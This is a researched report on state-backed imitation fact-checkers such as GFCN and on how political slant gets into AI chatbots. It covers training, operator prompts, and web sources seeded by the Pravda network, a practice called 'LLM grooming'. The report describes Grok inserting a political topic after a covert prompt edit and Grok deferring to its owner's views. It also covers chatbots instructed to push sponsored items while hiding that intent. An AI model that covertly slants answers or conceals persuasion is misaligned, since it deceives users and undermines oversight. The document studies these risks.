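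These totals show what interests GFCN, but we can learn little about its accuracy from them. Any organisation that watches the media will criticise it, and Lupa didn't run the same count on an IFCN member for comparison. The reviewers also have a stake. Lupa belongs to the IFCN, whose members GFCN attacks, and Deutsche Welle is Germany's publicly funded international broadcaster. Their most persuasive findings are therefore those that readers can check for themselves.

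In Deutsche Welle's best example, a GFCN article on Romania's elections cited the 2024 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The article claimed that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees, 14% backed the EU's actions on Ukraine and 13% favoured making Ukraine a candidate for membership. Deutsche Welle checked the survey and found much higher support for EU policies on Ukraine. This was a serious error because the article's argument depended on those numbers. But Deutsche Welle reviewed only "several" articles and doesn't say how it chose them, so we can't infer from its findings how often GFCN gets things wrong.

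GFCN has also failed in what it chose to refute or leave out. In one early check, it tried to refute claims of an assassination attempt on Vladimir Putin, in response to a story in the British tabloid The Sun about a burning limousine. Rosauro points out that The Sun had not claimed it was an attack. In another article, GFCN blamed the Soros family for organising protests against Donald Trump in April 2025, because two of the groups involved had received grants from the family's foundation. Deutsche Welle replied that the grants were for general work, that the groups had dozens of funders, and that GFCN had ignored the rest of the coalition.

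A third article, by Christelle Néant, a French-born writer who took Russian citizenship in 2023, called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol "legal". It didn't mention the occupation or the forced displacement of civilians. It ended with a disclaimer that it reflected the author's personal position. GFCN's code tells fact-checkers not to express personal opinions in their published material, though they may do so outside their professional work. GFCN could call the piece an opinion column, but as Nilsson-Julien notes, nothing except the disclaimer distinguished it from the site's "fact-checks".

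### Does GFCN's defence hold up?

Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, told Lupa that the network is independent. In his view, a propagandist starts from an answer and gathers whatever supports it, while GFCN starts from a question. He challenged critics to identify specific publications and say what is untrue in them.

The challenge is fair, and the Eurobarometer article meets it. His distinction between questions and answers also works against GFCN in a dispute over Trump's claim that Zelensky had 4% support. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita rated the claim false, citing the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. GFCN sided with Trump and rejected the institute's telephone polls, saying they were not anonymous, secure or representative. GFCN offered no better survey, so it had no evidence for the 4% figure, though wartime telephone polls may well have these weaknesses.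 Someone who began by asking how popular Zelensky was would have needed an estimate, or would have had to say that nobody knew. GFCN instead demanded strong proof that Trump's figure was wrong, but accepted the figure itself without evidence.

Guerreiro's challenge is also too narrow, because a publication can favour one side without printing anything untrue. Res Publica, which is scathing about GFCN, concedes that GFCN's information is "often not necessarily wrong" but complains that it avoids Russian topics. Stephen Hutchings, a professor of Russian studies at the University of Manchester, told Lupa that much of GFCN's output rebuts Western accusations against the Kremlin. None of these reviews reports how often GFCN examines the Russian government's statements and finds them false, the figure that would test Guerreiro's claim most directly. The errors, the one-sided choice of targets and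 the founders' remarks still make a strong case that GFCN is a disguised advocate, but there isn't enough evidence to say that most of its articles are false.

### How the networks' rules compare

On paper, GFCN and the IFCN ask for many of the same things.

| | GFCN | IFCN |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Individuals and organisations | Registered organisations, but none whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls |
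| Sources | Members check that sources are reliable and give information about them | Members identify all significant evidence so that readers can repeat the work, and normally check key points against more than one named source |
| Funding | No rule on disclosure | Independent organisations list every source of 5% or more of their revenue |
| Nonpartisanship | Members "strive to be objective" and "try to be neutral" | Members apply one standard to everyone, don't focus unduly on one side and don't take policy positions |
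| Corrections | Members repair the consequences of errors, with GFCN's help if needed | Members publish a corrections policy and try to make sure that readers see the correction |
| Who checks | GFCN, through random checks | Independent assessors, using 31 criteria, with review by an advisory board |

GFCN's code asks members to disclose their sources and methods so that others can reproduce the results, but its articles often fail to do this, judging by the consistent faults in sourcing that Deutsche Welle reported. Given what the code asks, Rosauro goes too far in writing that GFCN has no criteria for citing sources.

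The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) resembles the IFCN. It accepts only registered organisations and expects them to be open about their sources and try to be nonpartisan. According to *International networks*, a page by the British fact-checker Full Fact, applicants go through a blind evaluation, then a governance body decides on their applications and reviews members every two years. EDMO adds that members elect the bodies that certify them.

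GFCN's code mainly omits rules on funding and state control. A state news agency founded the association, so a ban on state-controlled editors would be awkward for it. Its membership terms also make independence harder. Rosauro reports that members must pay an undisclosed annual fee, keep the network's confidential information secret and obey Russian law wherever they live. GFCN also excludes anyone whom Russia has banned as "extremist". Montaña-Niño and colleagues note that Russia has closed most of its independent organisations or given them labels such as "extremist" and "foreign agent", so the rule can keep out the people most likely to contradict the government. By contrast, the 73 members that Lupa counted in 2025 included a serving Venezuelan vice-minister and Lapsha Media, a "fact-checking agency" that is a Dialog project.

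### What an outsider can check

Most of what makes a fact-checker look trustworthy is easy to copy. The website in the invented race between Adams and Baker could adopt the IFCN's code word for word. It could add a six-step rating scale, a methodology page, a corrections policy, links under every verdict and even the IFCN's badge. The IFCN evidently foresaw misuse of the badge, since it warns in its code that an organisation displaying it is a signatory only if it appears on the IFCN's own list.

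That list is harder to fake because the site's operator doesn't control it. The IFCN also publishes its assessments. IFCN (2022), an assessment of France 24's fact-checking unit, includes the unit's written answers and the name of the assessor, Laurent Bigot, who marked each criterion. GFCN could publish assessments too, but it would be marking its own members. An outsider therefore needs to find out whether there are assessors and who appoints them.

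Certification is an imperfect test. Montaña-Niño and colleagues warn against treating every unaccredited fact-checker as a fraud, since some follow the same standards but have never applied for accreditation. A certified organisation may also be biased, because an assessor can't recheck every verdict.

Conduct can tell an outsider more than written promises. Anyone can open a fact-check, follow its links and see whether the sources support it, as Deutsche Welle did with the Eurobarometer. Corrections leave traces as well. Deutsche Welle's article on GFCN ends with a dated note admitting that it had first misnamed ANO Dialog. GFCN promises timely corrections, but Media Bias/Fact Check's *Global Fact Checking Network* says that investigators documented edits to its articles after publication that it did not disclose. (This comes from a secondary rating site, so it deserves some caution. Archived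 copies of the articles could settle it.)

Outsiders can check funding statements against company registers and sanctions lists, but a determined operator can hide the source of money by routing it through an intermediary. Lapsha Media called itself a project of an "autonomous non-commercial" organisation, and it took a search of public records to show that the government controlled that organisation.

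The most demanding test is whether an evaluator ever publishes findings that hurt its patron. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told Deutsche Welle that journalists must be free to contradict the government and that she doubted GFCN would allow it. An imitator could pass by publishing a few harmless criticisms, so the findings would have to concern things the patron cares about. GFCN would have to publish damaging findings about Russian conduct in Ukraine, and the campaign site would have to publish a damaging verdict on Adams in the last week of the race.

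### Imitators in other countries

Montaña-Niño and colleagues examined nine self-described fact-checkers outside the recognised networks, in Russia, China, India, Singapore and Brazil. They analysed posts from September and October 2023 and scored each organisation on seven criteria, such as whether it listed its owners, disclosed its funding and had avoided criticism from the IFCN. They deducted one point for each criterion an organisation failed.

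| Fact-checker | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| War on Fakes | Russia | −6 |
| Verdade dos Fatos | Brazil | −5 |
| OpIndia | India | −3 |
| Brasil contra Fake | Brazil | −3 |
| Factually | Singapore | −3 |
| Lapsha Media | Russia | −3 |
| Youju China Fact Check | China | −3 |
| Chinese Internet United Rumor-Debunking Platform | China | −2 |
| PIB Fact Check | India | −1 |

The two best scores went to government operations. PIB Fact Check belongs to the Indian government's press bureau and lists its owner and funding, so it lost only one of the seven points. Yet it cited sources in only about 20% of its posts, and it sometimes relied on confidential or unattributed statements when attacking opposition politicians. The score measures openness about ownership and funding, not fairness. One of the seven points depends on the IFCN's opinion, so the score can't independently confirm that the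 IFCN's judgements are right.

Most of these state bodies operate openly, unlike War on Fakes. Singapore's government runs Factually, which supports corrections under the country's law against online falsehoods and often targets the opposition, activists and foreign media. Brasil contra Fake is also an official project. Lupa examined the project's first 168 articles and found that 52% debunked rumours without relying on any externally verifiable source. Readers who know that a government is judging its own critics can take that into account, though the label "fact-check" may lead some of them not to.

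Non-state outlets such as Verdade dos Fatos and OpIndia have used the tactic too. Verdade dos Fatos was a social media account that promoted Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro while claiming to "fact-check the fact-checkers". OpIndia favours Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the IFCN rejected its application because it found OpIndia partisan.

Youju is harder to classify. It says it follows the IFCN's standards, and it works with volunteers and journalism schools, but it has to avoid subjects that Chinese censors forbid. Its contributors may be entirely sincere, and any bias in its work could come just from the state restricting what they may check.

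None of the nine published a verdict that a claim was true. PolitiFact also prefers to check doubtful claims, but it rates some of them true. A fact-checker that only finds falsehoods may still be honest, since debunking rumours is a legitimate job. But its readers will never see it confirm something its opponents got right.

The study covers nine cases selected because they looked problematic or had a clear political purpose, so it can't show how common imitation is. It does show that governments well beyond Russia use the fact-checking format. The evidence of hidden control is clearest for the Russian projects.

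### How many people do they reach?

War on Fakes still had about 622,000 Telegram followers in September 2023, and a prominent Russian propagandist's repost of one item drew almost 200,000 views. DFRLab attributes the channel's appeal partly to authority bias, people's tendency to trust a source because it seems authoritative. But the lab didn't test whether the channel changed anyone's mind. It also says the material circulated mostly among Russian speakers, whom state media had told for years that the West was waging an information war on them. Many subscribers may have already believed what they read.

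GFCN's own following was tiny. In September 2025 Res Publica reported that GFCN had four YouTube subscribers and 92 followers on X, and that none of its 26 videos had more than 14 views. One of its members, the news site International Reporters, has just over 56,000 subscribers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin-Funded International Reporters Promotes Russian Propaganda on Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. Even that audience is modest, and the figure comes from a Ukrainian government-backed outlet with reason to stress the threat.

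According to MediaConnect's *What solutions are there to the hijacking of fact-checking?*, Jeanne Cavelier of Reporters Without Borders argues that the aim is less to convince people than to confuse them about what is real. Even if so, a site has to reach people to confuse them. GFCN probably has a better chance of influence through others who repeat its material, such as officials, sympathetic writers and the Pravda network, a group of copycat news sites that promoted its launch. Follower counts would not measure this spread or any use of the pages by AI systems.

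GFCN remains active. In October 2026 it called on the United Nations to check the information on a memorial in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops massacred civilians in 2022. GFCN says Google permanently blocked its account on November 19, citing export restrictions and sanctions. *Международные фактчекеры объявили, что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт* (Mironov, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Vesti, reports GFCN's statement but includes no comment from Google. GFCN objects that it isn't under sanctions. Even if that is true, Google could still have had a reason to act, because GFCN's director and its co-founder, ANO Dialog, are both under sanctions. GFCN says it will go on publishing through other platforms.

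## How does a tilt get into an AI evaluator?

GFCN's members write its articles, so any slant in them comes from people, but a language model can acquire a slant that nobody chose. If the site that rates claims by Adams and Baker favours Adams, the cause may be the model's post-training, the operator's instructions, or the web pages the model retrieves before answering.

| Route | Who controls it | What trace it leaves | Does it need intention? |
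|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who retrains an open model | Differences between copies of the model saved before and after training | No |
| Operator instructions | Whoever runs the service | The system prompt and its past versions, if the operator publishes them | No, but it is the easiest route for someone who wants a tilt |
| Retrieved sources | Publishers, and whoever runs the search tool | Links in the answer | None from the chatbot's maker, though a publisher may have planned it |

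### Post-training

Researchers have often assumed that a model gets its biases from its pre-training text. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), for example, explains models' preferences for some countries this way. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this assumption on seven models from American, French and Chinese developers by comparing each model's base version, which has had only pre-training, with the finished chat version.

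The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, and the other calls the intrusion deliberate. Each model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, the one that acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied the countries' roles and the order of the answers, so that a tendency to side with the defender or pick the first option would cancel out. They scored each model by the logarithm of the odds that it favoured China. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

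Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the clearest result. Its base version scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, even though Bladon and Bent describe its training text as mainly Chinese. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. During post-training, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi.

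The evidence for a general rule is weaker than the evidence about Qwen. If the direction of each developer's shift were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The Western models didn't necessarily favour their own countries either. In English, the French model Mistral scored −1.46 on France, though it seldom gave a usable answer in that language. All the models were small, and a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal.

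Telling a model to be neutral can reduce such a tilt without removing it. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1. The preference also extended to invented countries. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. It can't have learned anything about how Zhaodong behaves, so the name alone must have affected the rating.

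AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether a model's fact-checking verdict on a claim depends on the job of the person who posts it. They took 1,792 claims that PolitiFact had already rated and attached invented profiles, so that the same claim might come from a line cook or an accountant. The profiles also included irrelevant details, such as star signs and pets, which showed how far training shifts a model's verdicts for no good reason. They then measured how much more likely a model was to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, and whether post-training changed that gap.

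They covered six model families, one of which failed a validity check. The gap grew by more than background noise in only two models, both of which used versions of Tülu-3, an openly published recipe of training data and procedures that other developers can reuse. The most informative comparison is between two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's own post-training left the gap almost unchanged, while Tülu-3 widened it by up to about 0.8 percentage points.

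AlDahoul and Zaki had copies of the other affected model, OLMo-2 32B, from each stage of training. The base model was slightly more lenient towards posters with lower-status jobs. This reversed during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The researchers could read the poster's job from the model's activations equally well before and after, so training had changed the direction in which a job shifted the verdict rather than making the model more sensitive to jobs. They wrote down this prediction before testing 400 new claims, and it held.

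The practical effect is tiny, since about 2% of paired profiles received different verdicts. On that measure, training mostly removed leniency towards lower-status posters. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested in October 2026 judged those posters more harshly.

AlDahoul and Zaki couldn't find the cause, which should worry an investigator more. They searched all 866,138 example conversations from the fine-tuning stage and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. They think the cause is probably spread thinly through the data. Probably nobody intended the effect. But if a developer deliberately made a model harder on Baker's supporters and spread the lesson as thinly, a search of the training data might also find nothing, and most developers don't publish that data.

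In a secondary test on 552 politically neutral claims, Tülu-3 training made the Llama-based model more doubtful of posters labelled "Proud Republican" than of those labelled "Proud Democrat", while OLMo-2 shifted in the opposite direction. AlDahoul and Zaki warn that the test has confounds. If the result holds up, a developer could copy another's training recipe in good faith and get a tilt that the original model did not have.

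We also can't infer a tilt from the trainer's loyalties. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four models that different groups had fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. They asked about ten contested wartime subjects, including the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation the least, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply take their makers' side, and is a good reason to test a model's answers before drawing conclusions from who made it.

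An outsider needs a model's base version to tell whether post-training caused a tilt. Developers of open models sometimes release it, but AlDahoul and Zaki had no base version of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models they tested. They could describe how those models behaved but not determine whether post-training was the cause.

### Operator instructions

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but it can be hard to work out afterwards what an instruction did, as Grok's troubles in 2025 show.

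On May 14, 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to X users, even when they had asked about something else. According to IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. If so, someone tilted Grok on purpose, without xAI or users knowing. xAI didn't identify the person, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok produced a supposed wording of the instruction, but language models often make such things up. xAI promised tighter checks on prompt changes and constant monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

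The published prompts became evidence two months later, when users noticed Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions. Willison's *Grok* (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports another user's test, in which 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

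Willison found no instruction telling Grok to follow its owner. Grok readily recited its prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. He guessed that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. In another user's run, Grok found its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

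xAI's explanation matched Willison's guess: asked what it thought, Grok had tried to "align itself with the company". The company first stated that this was not the policy it wanted and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). It then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. So the operator's instructions were probably the remedy here and not the cause.

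The evidence supports only "probably", because xAI's published prompts were incomplete. On July 8, just before Grok 4's release, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI experimented with Grok's instructions and blamed three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said that together they led Grok to reinforce any hatred already in a thread. Willison points out that the wording about political correctness was missing from the prompts on GitHub, which he had read before blaming different lines. xAI was updating that collection by hand, and he urged it to publish every new prompt automatically.

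The three lines read like clumsy attempts to make Grok entertaining, so a prompt can do a lot of harm without anyone intending it. But the prompt may not be the whole explanation. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change of prompt wouldn't make other companies' models racist. If he is right, Grok's training had left it unusually susceptible to such a change.

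An outsider may be able to detect a slanted instruction without seeing the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested its auditing method on two versions of Grok 4's real prompt, one of them edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method seemed to work on this long prompt as it had on shorter, artificial ones, but a single edited prompt is weak evidence.

Grok has changed a good deal since then. Its maker, xAI, now goes by SpaceXAI and released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (Hall, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared answers about abortion from Grok 3, collected in February 2026, with answers from Grok 4.3, collected in July. The content of the answers had changed, and so had the kinds of users who received an answer. The shift fits Musk's public statements, but the study couldn't establish whether xAI had intended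 it or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions. Nobody can rerun the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

### Retrieved sources

A chatbot that searches the web can pass on a publisher's slant even if its training and instructions are fair. NewsGuard's audit, in which 48.2% of 168 election answers cited a partisan site resembling local news, shows how often this can happen. NewsGuard's analysts published it in *Politico* on September 25, 2026, under the headline "'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms". ("Pink slime" is a nickname for such sites.)

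The audit's prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown gives the share of answers that cited at least one partisan site:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages imply only 24 answers per chatbot, so the ranking is rough. Because NewsGuard built its prompts around known partisan sites, a voter asking ordinary questions would probably see them cited less often. The finding that chatbots almost never disclose a site's partisanship is more reliable. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

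Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often, so the gap doesn't prove that the chatbots lean left. A search tool that simply returns what is available will favour whichever side publishes more, regardless of what its maker wants.

NewsGuard has a direct commercial interest in these results. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and an audit showing that chatbots don't label partisan sources is good advertising for the extension. *Politico* didn't replicate the work, but a separate NPR investigation offers some support. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of lookalike sites in 19 responses about competitive House races, roughly half of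 those NPR collected. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. A developer therefore has some control over this route, even though it doesn't write the pages.

Links are usually better evidence than the other routes leave, because anyone can follow them, but they lead to a website and not to its owner. In Alaska, it took a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, to connect the Alaska Navigator with One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. NPR could not connect the House sites to an owner.

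### Does the Pravda network change chatbots' answers?

The Pravda network is the largest known attempt to exploit this route. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026) of CheckFirst, which sells detailed data on the network, counted 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages as of October 28, 2026. The sites publish only material copied in bulk from Telegram channels, official websites and Russian state media, above all TASS, which co-founded GFCN. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the network still adds about 18,000 articles a day.

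Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reported in 2025 that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This is partly why many researchers think the intended audience is software. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says the network almost certainly aims to shape the answers of language models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". That is plausible, though the volume of output could also serve to impress whoever pays for the network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

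The articles could reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or through its searches. DFRLab found around 40,000 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Developers filter what they collect, so some of this material may never reach a finished model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes a model whose makers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. To show that training on the articles had changed a model's answers, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

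There is more evidence about chatbots that search the web, but it conflicts. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers. The following month Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the disinformation. Thirty-four answers, almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

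Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim while warning that it was disinformation. The last complaint is serious because we'd want an impartial evaluator to give such a warning. But in their own results, about a third of the 30 other answers that cited Pravda sites presented them as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a copying operation the standing of a news organisation.

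Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds whatever else exists. All 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked stories produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts.

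The data support the first half of this argument better than the second. A shortage of good sources seems to explain when Pravda sites show up in chatbots' answers. But an operation that wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish on neglected subjects, where it has no competition. Its successes would look the same as these. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) raises this possibility, citing earlier research that found hostile states may be targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that someone can create a void artificially.

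For ordinary questions in English, the better-documented study suggests that the network had little effect in 2025. Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, and the risk is probably greater in smaller languages, where a search for a local story may find several Pravda copies and no independent reporting. The network has also published more than five million articles in 2026 alone.

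## Can users notice a slanted answer?

A slanted chatbot would do less harm if users noticed the slant and discounted it. But noticing a slant is not the same as resisting it. One voter might see that the campaign site favours Adams and still come away thinking better of Adams's tax plan, while another might miss the slant and not change their mind.

### The first experiments

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment on Biden and Trump that Stray cites. Of the 935 registered voters they recruited, 695 discussed politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, and the other 240 wrote down their own political thoughts. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden.

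Among people who talked to a model, average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Support rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters. It stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters, so Stray's summary that people of all leanings shifted isn't quite right.

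Obvious bias may have been less persuasive to people who disagreed with it. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, moved them by 3.3. Some Trump supporters reacted against what they saw as left-wing bias and became firmer in their views. Across all conversations with Trump supporters, though, the link between a model's bias and its effect was not statistically significant. Potter and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the bias or something else about talking to a model caused the shift.

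In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) isolated the slant by adding hidden text to users' messages that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as a liberal or a conservative. They kept a neutral version for comparison and randomly assigned each of 299 Democrats and Republicans to one version. In one task, participants asked the model about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model.

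| Average change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Every change was towards the model's bias and away from the participants' own party, although the last change is small enough to be chance. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but differed in emphasis. The conservative one emphasised "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one "a more equitable society", phrases in which a fact-checker would find little to correct.

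Only 54% of the people who used a biased version said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, which is close to what they would have scored by guessing yes or no. The analysis also ignored people who called the neutral version biased, so we can't tell how many of the 54% really detected the bias. Those who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't, though Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

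### Later experiments on hidden influence

Newer work supports the finding that a biased model can move people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. Familiarity with language models made no difference, which counts against Fisher and colleagues' tentative result that people who said they knew more about AI were slightly harder to sway.

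The effect has limits. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) extended the earlier design to US defence spending, a subject people already have opinions about. Its chatbots still shifted attitudes, but liberals often resisted the one that argued for a bigger budget, and some users moved the other way.

Politeness may make a model's position harder to see. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot had agreed with them, but they were less accurate when it had disagreed. The paper suggests that the chatbot's respectful tone softened the disagreement.

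The most detailed evidence on concealment comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The last column gives the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero.

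| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

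Hiding its intent cut the chatbot's advantage over chance by about half, but it still easily beat the search page. Detection was low mainly because people didn't suspect anything. Only 14.6% of those who used the chatbot that hid its intent reported any bias. When people suspected the chatbot that pushed openly, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

These results may not carry over fully to politics, because Baker's supporters have a reason to argue with praise for Adams, while few people have a loyalty that would make them argue against a recommended novel. Still, the experiment shows that an operator can make a slant harder to notice by adding one instruction, though the answer becomes somewhat less persuasive.

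A model's slant can influence people even outside a conversation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Most didn't realise that the suggestions were biased, and The Transmitter reports that most called them "reasonable and balanced". The work was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

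### Do Democrats and Republicans see the same slant?

People are more likely to notice a slant when someone asks them to look for one. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Users perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's.

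The team repeated the test on models available by late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall writes that Grok now scored as the most left-leaning and Gemini as roughly neutral, and that Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models.

Grok's results were different in a study of newer versions. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed policies without telling them which model wrote each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 on the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 on the more conservative side. Grok 4.1 scored 0.61 and 0.60. The study measured approval rather than perceived slant, which may explain part of the change.

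The Stanford and Dartmouth team also told models to be neutral, and users then saw less bias. The effect was greatest among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On the death penalty, an Alibaba model had called for abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides.

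The neutral answers also used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. But disguised advocates can easily copy that vocabulary while choosing weaker arguments for one side. Andrew Hall warns that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or be right and seem slanted. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers add that they measured what users perceive and did not assess companies' motives.

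### Why complaints are weak evidence

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) first demonstrated the hostile media effect. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched the same American television reports on a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. One cause is that partisans disagree about the facts themselves, so a report that gives both sides equal weight seems to each side to favor the other. Lee Ross told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it's white, both will say that someone who calls it grey is biased.

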